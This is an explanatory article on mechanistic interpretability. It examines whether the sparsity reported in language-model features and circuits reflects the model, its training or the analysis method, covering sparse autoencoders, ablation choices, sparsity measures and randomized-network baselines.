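# Whether the sparsity found inside neural networks comes from the model, its training or the method

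## Features, circuits and four places sparsity can come from

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers and connections inside it. They often report that their explanations are sparse, meaning that few of the available parts matter. In a typical case, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should continue with "have", not "has". The model has 458,752 neurons of the kind examined, and about 200 were enough to reproduce nearly all of its preference for the correct verb.

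Grammatical number may well occupy a very small part of Llama. But some of the sparsity could have come from the investigators' choices. They ranked the neurons and kept the top of the list, decided what to put in place of all the others, and used sentences built from a few templates. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises that list layer by layer. The numbers at any point along the way are activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, whose several attention heads move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output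 to a running total called the residual stream. After layer i, the total is

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention block and mᵢ the output of the MLP.

The MLP contains a longer list of numbers, called neurons (14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B), and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. This gives individual neurons a special status, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The residual stream has no such basis. One could multiply it by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically although every entry is different. We therefore learn very little about the model by counting the active entries in its residual stream.

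A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean or the subject being plural. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. If the directions d₁, d₂ and so on stand for features, and f₁, f₂ and so on give the strength of each, then an activation vector x is roughly

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

with b a constant offset. Things would be simple if every feature had its own neuron. Often it does not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

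### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied the idea with a tiny network that squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

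The smallest case, two features stored in a single number, shows why this can work. If the features have weights of +1 and −1 and b is zero, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network rebuilds the first feature as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second as ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both values are exactly right when only one feature is present, but when both are present they cancel, wholly or in part, and the answer is wrong. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, both are present in a quarter of all inputs. If each is present one time in a hundred, both are present in only one input in ten thousand. Sharing space therefore causes almost no errors when features are rare, but many when they are common.

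Elhage and colleagues assumed this rarity in their toy model. They generated the data themselves and set each feature to zero with a probability they chose. Their model shows what a network can do when features are sparse, but they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either, as a calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the prediction penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the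 loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two features, even though no directions overlap. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, an investigator needs some way to pull them apart. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Each entry of z is a latent, with its own direction in the decoder, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

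‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large sample of activations. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty: it adds up the sizes of all the latents' activations and multiplies the sum by λ, a number that the researcher sets. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

A plain count of active latents would be a more obvious penalty, but it wouldn't guide gradient descent, the stepwise procedure that trains these networks, because almost every small adjustment leaves the count unchanged. Researchers usually also fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening all its directions to compensate.

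The penalty is an example of a sparsity prior, which is any part of a method or training procedure that favours answers using few units. An SAE needs one because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out, the decomposition has many equivalent solutions without sparsity. For example, the activation (1, 1) in a plane is the sum of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1. It is also a single diagonal direction of length one, with strength √2 (about 1.41). Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the pair and 1.41λ for the diagonal, so the training objective favours the diagonal if all three directions are in the dictionary. The network may really have one diagonal feature, but if it has two separate features that happened to be present together, the SAE's description is sparser than the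 truth.

A variant called the top-k SAE replaces the penalty with a hard limit, keeping the k largest latents for each activation vector and setting the others to zero. Barez and colleagues say that researchers commonly report values of k from 32 to 150. If k is 32, no activation vector can have more than 32 active latents, whatever the network is like.

### Circuits, ablation and pruning

Whereas features describe what a network represents, a circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that the investigator claims carries out a particular task. Its nodes may be attention heads, neurons or latents, and its edges are the paths information takes between them. A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must continue "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna".

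Researchers often begin searching for a circuit with attribution, which scores each unit by its estimated contribution to an output. They first pick a measure of performance, such as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A typical attribution method then multiplies the change in a unit's activation between two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the performance measure changes with that activation. The units with the highest scores go into the circuit.

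Attribution only estimates a unit's effect. To check it, investigators use ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation and seeing what changes. What they replace it with matters a good deal:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but it can put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use.
- Mean ablation substitutes the unit's average over a dataset. It removes what is particular to one input and leaves whatever is common to all of them.
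- Counterfactual ablation substitutes the unit's value from a matched input with a different answer, for example "The parent" in place of "The parents". Everything that the two inputs share stays intact, and the circuit has to account only for the difference between them.

To grade a whole circuit, investigators ablate everything outside it and compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

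Each term is a value of the performance measure, and the baseline is its value when every unit under study is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the baseline is 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.6, then faithfulness is 0.9. The 200 neurons in the subject-verb example had a faithfulness close to 1 under mean ablation.

Pruning approaches the same problem by removing parts of the network. Some pruning methods test the network's edges one at a time and delete those whose ablation has little effect. Others use gradient descent to learn a mask, which marks each unit or weight as kept or removed. They aim to keep as little as possible while the network still performs the task, so they also use a sparsity prior.

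### Where the sparsity comes from

When few units turn out to be active or important, the sparsity could have come from any of four places, or from more than one.

| Source | Example | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Most texts contain no Korean, so a latent for Korean is silent on most texts | A different collection of texts |
| Ordinary training | A network trained only to predict the next token might come to rely on a few attention heads for IOI | A different training run or design |
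| Training with a deliberate sparsity pressure | Developers force most of a network's weights to be zero | Training without the constraint |
| The method of analysis | A top-k SAE with k set to 32 never shows more than 32 active latents | A different value of k |

Three of these sources may have contributed to the subject-verb result. The sentences follow four simple templates, so they use only a small part of Llama's grammatical ability. Ordinary training may have concentrated the handling of grammatical number in a few neurons. And a procedure that ranks neurons and tests those at the top will test short lists before long ones. Deliberate pressure toward sparsity is the least likely source, since Arora and colleagues used a model Meta had already released and did no sparse training of their own.

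The most important distinction is between sparsity produced by the method and sparsity produced by training, because sparsity produced by the method is not a property of the model. For example, raising k from 32 to 64 can double the number of active latents without changing the network under study, so it is a mistake to report that count as a fact about the network.

Sparsity produced by training is a real property of the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, for example, train transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. An investigator who finds few connections in such a network has described it correctly, but the finding depends on that training and gives no reason to expect the same of a network trained without the constraint. The sparse connections are both manufactured and discovered, because the developers put them in the network and investigators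 can then find them there. Sparsity that comes from the data is also real, but it depends on the texts the investigator used.

A sparsity prior in the method is not enough reason to dismiss a result. A top-k SAE fixes the number of active latents but not how well they reconstruct the activations, so a good reconstruction from 32 latents is some evidence about the network. The better the same SAE would have done on activations with no sparse structure, the weaker that evidence is.

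### The strong feature hypothesis and the case against it

Disputes over particular findings reflect a more general disagreement about what neural networks are like. Elhage and colleagues proposed that the networks people train are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The imagined larger network has a neuron for every feature and no interference between features, and the real network is a compressed version of it. If this is correct, an SAE that finds sparse features is undoing the compression and discovering sparsity that was already there. Bricken and colleagues designed their SAE on this reasoning, but took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

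Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argued against the most ambitious version of this picture in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith separates the weak claim that networks represent some or many of their features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Much work on SAEs also assumes that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand in isolation. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the strong claim. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

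Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak claim well, but that no number of successful examples can establish the strong one. There is also a problem with the catalogue itself. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with more latents than it needs might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Each input would then need one active latent where the model uses two, which is the same error as the diagonal direction. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate latent for every data point would explain nothing.

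Smith's deeper objection, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. A chess program needs some record of the board, but it may move its knights correctly without any internal item that stands for the rule about knights. The rule may exist only in the combined behavior of many parts of the program. Other internal items, like a loop counter in ordinary software, may have a definite role but no meaning in terms of the input. A search for interpretable directions is liable to miss both such rules and such items.

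SAEs can still be useful despite this, and Smith says they probably need only the weak claim and superposition. The two sides differ over what a sparse description leaves out. Even if only the weak claim is true, an SAE returns a short list of latents for every input, and the list doesn't show what computation is missing. This may not matter much to an investigator who wants to show that a model represents a particular thing, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to rule out that the model is doing anything else.

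## Choosing the units to count and the measure of sparsity

Whether a few units explain most of a behaviour depends on four choices: which units to count, how to measure concentration, how much counts as "most", and what to put in place of the units left out. The choice of units alone can greatly change the answer. Arora and colleagues found that Llama's subject-verb circuits were about 100 times smaller when they counted the neurons inside the MLPs than when they counted the entries of the MLPs' outputs. They used the same model, sentences and ranking method both times.

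### Five measures

Suppose an investigator has scored each of N units for its importance, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the sizes of the scores, ignoring signs. There are several ways to turn this list into a statement about sparsity:

- The count of nonzeros is the number of scores that differ from zero. Measured scores are almost never exactly zero, so in practice researchers count the scores above some threshold, and the answer depends on the threshold.
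- The Gini coefficient comes from the study of inequality in wealth. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest and S as their sum, it is 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/S) × (N − k + ½)/N. It is 0 when all units score the same and approaches 1 when a single unit out of many has everything.
- The participation ratio is (Σc)² / Σc², the squared sum of the absolute values over the sum of the squares. If m units have equal scores and the rest have none, it equals m, so one can read it as an effective number of units.
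- The top-k share is the sum of the k largest scores divided by the sum of all of them. Applied to attribution scores, it is a measure of attribution sparsity.
- Circuit size at a fixed faithfulness is the number of units, taken in order of score, that it takes to reach a chosen faithfulness such as 0.9. Unlike the other measures, it requires running the network with units ablated.

These measures can rank two profiles in opposite orders. Suppose profile A has one unit with a score of 10 and nine with a score of 1, and profile B has four units with a score of 4 and six with a score of 0.

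| Measure | Profile A | Profile B | Sparser profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of nonzeros | 10 | 4 | B |
| Count of scores above 2 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
| Participation ratio | 3.3 | 4 | A |
| Share of the top unit | 53% | 25% | A |
| Share of the top four units | 68% | 100% | B |

The count gives the opposite result when the threshold rises from 0 to 2, and so does the share when it covers the top four units instead of only the top one.

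In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, written for signal-processing engineers, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tried to find the best measure by checking fifteen against six criteria, most of them taken from economics. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. One criterion is that moving wealth from a rich person to a poorer one should lower sparsity, and another is that multiplying everyone's wealth by ten should leave it unchanged. The count of nonzeros fails the first of these, because a transfer between two people who both have money doesn't change how many have some.

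That recommendation needs care in interpretability, because one of the six criteria is that adding people with no wealth should increase sparsity. If a network has four units and all matter equally, the Gini coefficient is 0. If an investigator adds 96 units that do nothing, it rises to 0.96, while the participation ratio stays at 4. An SAE with a huge dictionary, most of it silent on the task, would get a high Gini coefficient even if the task involved many latents. Percentages have the same weakness. Someone who wants to read a circuit cares how many units it has, and 200 neurons are no easier to read when they come from a large pool of irrelevant units.

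### Rotating the axes

All of these measures require a list of units, but for some parts of a network that list is arbitrary. Suppose that making a subject plural changes four activations by the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Only one unit responds, so the participation ratio is 1, the lowest possible value. Under a suitable rotation of the axes, the same change becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The entries now sum to 2 and their squares sum to 1, so the participation ratio is 2²/1 = 4, the highest possible value for four units.

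Rotating the activations need not change the computation. Suppose the next step originally took a weighted sum of these activations with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), and the plural subject raised the result by 1. If the weights are rotated too, they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the result still rises by 4 × 0.25 = 1. An attribution method that multiplies each unit's change by its weight would give one unit a score of 1 before the rotation and four units a score of 0.25 each after it.

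Like the residual stream, the MLP outputs that feed into it have no privileged basis, so one can change their axes in this way. One can't do the same to the neurons' axes, because the neurons apply a nonlinear function. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the network computes.

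A privileged basis therefore matters for any claim about sparsity. A small count of neurons is a fact about the network, but a large count in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, may only reflect the investigator's unhelpful choice of axes. A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will, as polysemantic neurons show.

### How concentrated structureless scores look

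Even with well-chosen units, a list of scores with no structure in it can look sparse. Suppose the scores are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. The largest 10% by absolute size are those more than 1.645 standard deviations from zero, and their share of the total is

exp(−1.645²/2) ≈ 0.26

If the sizes instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the top fraction q of units holds a share q(1 − ln q) of the total attribution, or about 0.33 for q = 0.1. Random numbers can therefore produce a result in which a tenth of the units hold a third of the attribution. They also produce Gini coefficients well above zero, about 0.41 for the Gaussian scores and 0.5 for the exponential ones.

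The top 1% of units would hold about 4% of the total in the Gaussian case and 6% in the exponential one, so a network in which 1% of the units held half the attribution would be far more concentrated than either. But real scores needn't follow either distribution. A network with random weights might well produce a longer tail than both, and one can only find out by measuring it.

A unit's share of the total also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. If three units have scores of 5, −4 and 1, the signed total is 2, and the top unit accounts for 250% of it. With absolute values, the total is 10, and the same unit accounts for 50%. A reported share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total the researchers used.

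### Faithfulness, completeness and the choice of ablation

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit performs without the rest of the model. Its counterpart, completeness, measures how well the rest performs when one ablates the circuit:

completeness = (rest − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9, but the rest of the model still scores 2.5 without it, compared with 4 for the full model and 0 for the baseline, then completeness is 0.63 and the model evidently has other ways of doing much of the task. A small circuit with high faithfulness may therefore be only one of several sufficient sets of units.

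The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it must be and how well the units are ranked. If a better attribution method ranks the important units higher, the circuit shrinks even though the model is the same. The reported size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that is faithful enough. Some researchers avoid choosing a single cutoff by plotting faithfulness against size and measuring how far the whole curve lies from 1.

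The choice of ablation is just as consequential. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions that go into it:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole nodes, single edges or complete paths;
- what value to substitute;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
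- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made all six decisions the same way. Varying the decisions on published circuits, including the one for IOI in the small language model GPT-2, often changed the faithfulness scores considerably.

The fifth and sixth decisions show why. One way to test an IOI circuit is to run the model on a normal sentence and replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence with different names. Information about the original names can then reach the output only through the circuit. Another way is to run the model on the sentence with different names and restore the circuit's original activations. Both tests check whether the output resembles the full model's, but in the second, the restored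 activations can also affect the output through connections outside the circuit. A circuit with important edges missing could therefore pass the second test and fail the first.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the type of ablation. For example, mean ablation over IOI sentences preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to supply the shared information too, and would probably need more units.

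Even the formula for faithfulness varies. The original IOI study divided the circuit's score by the full model's without first subtracting a baseline from both. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.6 and the baseline 2, faithfulness is 90% by this formula but 80% with the baseline subtracted.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Testing every unit by ablation would take a separate run for each, so most studies rank units with gradients. A simple method multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient at one point, but this fails when that gradient doesn't represent the gradient over the whole change. Suppose performance rises one-for-one with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. If the activation goes from 0 to 2, performance rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the unit scores zero.

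Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two values:

score = (v − v′) × average gradient between v′ and v

Here v is the unit's activation on the original input and v′ is its activation on the counterfactual. In the example the average gradient is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct score of 1. Researchers approximate this average using a few points, each of which requires a backward pass. Arora and colleagues used ten points and moved each unit's own activation along the path. A widely used variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), moves the whole network's input instead.

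Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only a single backward pass. It computes gradients through a simplified copy of the network that gives the same output on a given input. The copy fixes the attention pattern, the rescaling of the residual stream and the curved part of the neurons' nonlinearity at their values for that input, so the remaining operations are mostly additions and multiplications by constants.

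In recent models, each neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so RelP halves the gradient at these products. Otherwise, attribution would count double. If the output is x × x, for example, its gradient is 2x, and multiplying by x gives 2x², twice the output. With this correction, the scores in each layer add up to the same total as those in the next.

Freezing the nonlinear parts could bias the ranking, since they are part of the computation. But if researchers test the circuits on the original model, as Arora and colleagues did, a poor ranking would make the circuits look larger than necessary, not smaller.

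### Subject-verb agreement in the neuron basis

Their experiment used four kinds of sentence, each with a subject whose number the verb must match:

| Kind of sentence | Beginning | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

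They ranked the units of each kind on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the relevant noun was singular or plural. They then kept the top k units, replaced the others with their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They measured performance as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

They repeated this for several kinds of unit. Four came directly from the model: the neurons, and the entries of the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. The others were latents from published SAEs trained on the last three of these. Earlier work had generally compared SAEs with the entries of the MLP outputs, which was unfair because the MLP outputs have no privileged basis. When the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients, the circuits made of neurons were about a hundredth the size of those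 made of MLP output entries, although Llama has more neurons than MLP output entries. The SAE latents still did somewhat better than the neurons. Switching to RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers ranked units without counterfactual sentences, and when they then also used zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The advantage also held in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, where using a wider SAE made little difference to the size of the SAE circuits. The neurons' scores were more spread out than those of the other raw units and had more outliers, so fewer neurons were needed for the same total effect.

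How sparse the result is still depends on what one counts. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two units, so their 200 units are neuron-and-position pairs, and some neurons appear more than once. The pool of such pairs is several times larger than the number of neurons in Llama. The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges, far more than anyone could read, to get above 80% faithfulness.

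In a second case study, the researchers' own selection added to the sparsity. To explain how an instruction-tuned version of Llama finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining, apart from 12 that they had excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Interventions supported this grouping, since amplifying or suppressing the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. But the researchers narrowed 257 neurons to 23 based on what they could interpret, so a diagram of the 23 looks much sparser than the circuit they found.

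These results count against the view that sparse circuits are mainly a product of sparse dictionaries. Llama was not trained to have small circuits, yet on these tasks its circuits needed as few neurons as SAE circuits needed latents. A small circuit therefore does not require a dictionary. Arora and colleagues make the broader claim that neurons in general are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, but they compare the two directly only on subject-verb agreement, a narrow and highly regular skill.

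It is still unclear whether the sparsity in the residual stream comes from the network or the dictionary. Counting raw entries gives large circuits and counting SAE latents gives small ones, so the small count does depend on having a dictionary here. But the network itself could still be sparse, because the raw entries are an arbitrary set of axes and a large count of them means little. Settling the question would require knowing whether the SAE has found the directions the network actually uses, and the size of its circuits can't show that. The counting also slightly favored the SAE circuits, because the researchers let the SAE's reconstruction error, which is a whole vector, enter a circuit as a single unit.

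Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) disagree that neuron circuits are sparse. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, they say that polysemantic neurons make circuits dense and hard to interpret, and they recommend SAE latents. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a neuron, since they include the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, the units that gave Arora and colleagues large circuits.

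CircuitLasso has a built-in sparsity prior. It uses linear regression to predict each unit's activation from those of earlier units, and it penalizes the total size of the connection weights, so a higher penalty gives fewer connections in any network. The penalty is likely to make the method miss weak connections, but it probably explains only a small part of the missing edges. On 17 test cases with known circuits, missing edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, compared with 75% and 72% for two gradient-based methods without the penalty.

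### The same task on different inputs, and different tasks

A circuit can be small and faithful without being *the* circuit for a task, because the important units might change from one input to the next or might be needed for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both possibilities in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

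For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers ranked the units and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons. The experiment tests whether the same units recur across examples. It can't show whether each example's circuit is sparse, because the researchers fixed the size of those circuits in advance.

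To measure this, they calculated reuse, the share of an average example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons, and with RelP it was 78.4% and 4.5%. If each example's top 10% were chosen at random, almost no unit would appear for half of 1,000 examples and reuse would be close to zero, so even neurons recur more often than they would by chance. Still, a list of the recurring neurons leaves out nearly all the neurons that the method found important in a typical example.

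The components' high reuse is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit containing 10% of its components has about 24. MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits for this model. The circuits therefore contained most of the model's MLP blocks whatever the task, and were almost certain to overlap heavily.

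Ablation confirmed that these circuits are not specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani compared the fall in accuracy when they ablated a task's own circuit with the average fall when they ablated the circuits of the other five. The difference, which they call the specificity gap, was as follows:

| Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

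With EAP-IG, ablating the components found for one task hurt the other tasks about as much as that one. Yet on most tasks, ablating a component circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. This common test can therefore show that a circuit is important without showing that it is specific to its task. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which directed about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text.

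The neuron circuits were much more specific, except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left the models' accuracy unchanged. These findings don't depend much on the ablation method. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for components and at 0.80 or more for neurons, and the conclusions were the same. The sensitivity that Miller and colleagues describe is a reason to check several ablation methods, but some results hold across them.

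These findings are compatible with the 200 neurons found for subject-verb agreement, because Arora and colleagues averaged attribution over many sentences with the same structure and looked for one set of neurons that works for all of them. Such a set can exist even if each sentence also involves many neurons of its own. But Li and Subramani's results make it risky to assume that a short list of neurons from one template would hold for other sentences about the same thing.

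SAE latents did not remove the trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, their reuse averaged 17.3% against 9.4% for neurons, mostly because of addition, and their specificity was nearly the same. The latent circuits were also about ten times smaller, averaging 226 units against 2,242. Much of this difference comes from how the circuits were defined, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the parity that Arora and colleagues found. Li and Subramani took 10% of the roughly 10,700 to 31,100 latents that had a nonzero score on a given example, but 10% of all 239,616 neurons. They found that ablating the smaller number of latents was about as damaging as ablating the neurons. This is some evidence in favour of SAEs, but it comes from one model, and ablating a latent in the residual stream is a different intervention from ablating a neuron in an MLP.

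The choice of attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of units two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If every circuit had 24 components, the two methods' circuits for the same task would share about 9, and EAP-IG's circuits for the two different tasks would share about 17. Neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped even less, at 0.16, but neuron circuits for different tasks had almost nothing in common, so the task had a clearer effect on which neurons were included.

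Finally, the researchers followed reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. They used a stricter standard, counting only components that appeared for at least 95% of examples. In the first 32 billion tokens of training, reuse was between 44% and 67%, depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, it was below 20% on every task except IOI, where it stayed between 19% and 26%. The method was the same at every checkpoint, so the decline must reflect a change in the network. But it is hard to read the early peak as a sign of well-organised circuits, because the model's accuracy on addition and the science questions was then still close to chance.

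## Comparing the trained network with a randomized one

Comparing checkpoints, as Li and Subramani did, is one way to isolate the effect of training. A more widely used check is to run the same method on a network that has learned nothing, and credit training only with the difference between the two results. The network that has learned nothing is a null model, meaning that it lacks the property of interest and so provides the value to expect from a measure when that property is absent.

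The best-known example comes from neuroscience, where researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for their number, and found some whose activity seemed to predict emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on 300 sentences from film reviews, using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some directions in the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive. A routine statistical correction would remove that result, but it wouldn't remove a finding from a trained network that is far above chance and yet no better than a random network's.

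*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It reads features from a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE, and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column below gives the randomized model's above-chance score as a share of the trained model's.

| Model | Random weights | Trained | Share reached without training |
|---|---|---|---|
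| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 36% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 52% |

On these figures, training accounts for about half to two thirds of the above-chance score. But training seems responsible for nearly all the features that score at least 0.75, since the random Qwen and Gemma models had none out of 175 and the random Mistral had 11. The share attributed to training therefore depends on the threshold, as much as the measured sparsity did.

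The result from one random network may also be a fluke. If the trained network beats all of B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest the comparison can give. With twenty random networks, that is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons* also lists null models that are more specific and need less compute, such as randomizing a single block of the network or rotating the activations at one layer. An investigator can also keep the trained network and randomize the SAE's dictionary, the kind of baseline that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines.

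Comparing trained and random networks is harder for circuits. A random network can't do the task, so the full network scores about the same as the baseline. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the difference between those two scores, which is close to zero. Researchers could still compare how concentrated the attribution scores are in each network, but a mask learned on a random network may itself create the ability to do the task.

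### Interpretable latents in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the weights from before training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared four versions of each model and a noise control:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
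| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random noise at every token | Trained |

In the random versions, each token has a fixed embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. The word "small" therefore always enters as the same vector, whereas in the noise control it enters as a different one every time. For the two re-randomized versions, the researchers drew each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix, to preserve the overall size of the weights.

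They trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, and k was 32. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B read passages that strongly activated it and wrote an explanation of what they had in common. In the scoring test, called fuzzing, the same model was given the explanation and passages with some tokens marked, and had to judge in which passages the marked tokens actually activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correctly marked passage above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

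The trained and random networks had similar scores, much closer to each other than to the noise control's. Reconstruction followed broadly the same pattern. The SAEs accounted for similar shares of the variation in the trained and random networks' activations, and often for far less in the noise control's. The re-randomized versions were closer to the trained network than the step-0 version was, probably because their weights were close in size to the trained ones. In two of the models, training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead gave much the same results.

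The noise control keeps the trained weights and the same kind of SAE, so if the SAE's sparsity prior were enough to produce interpretable latents, the control should have had them too. Its low scores suggest that the prior produces interpretable latents only when the activations have some regularity, and the results from the random networks suggest that fixed token embeddings can supply it.

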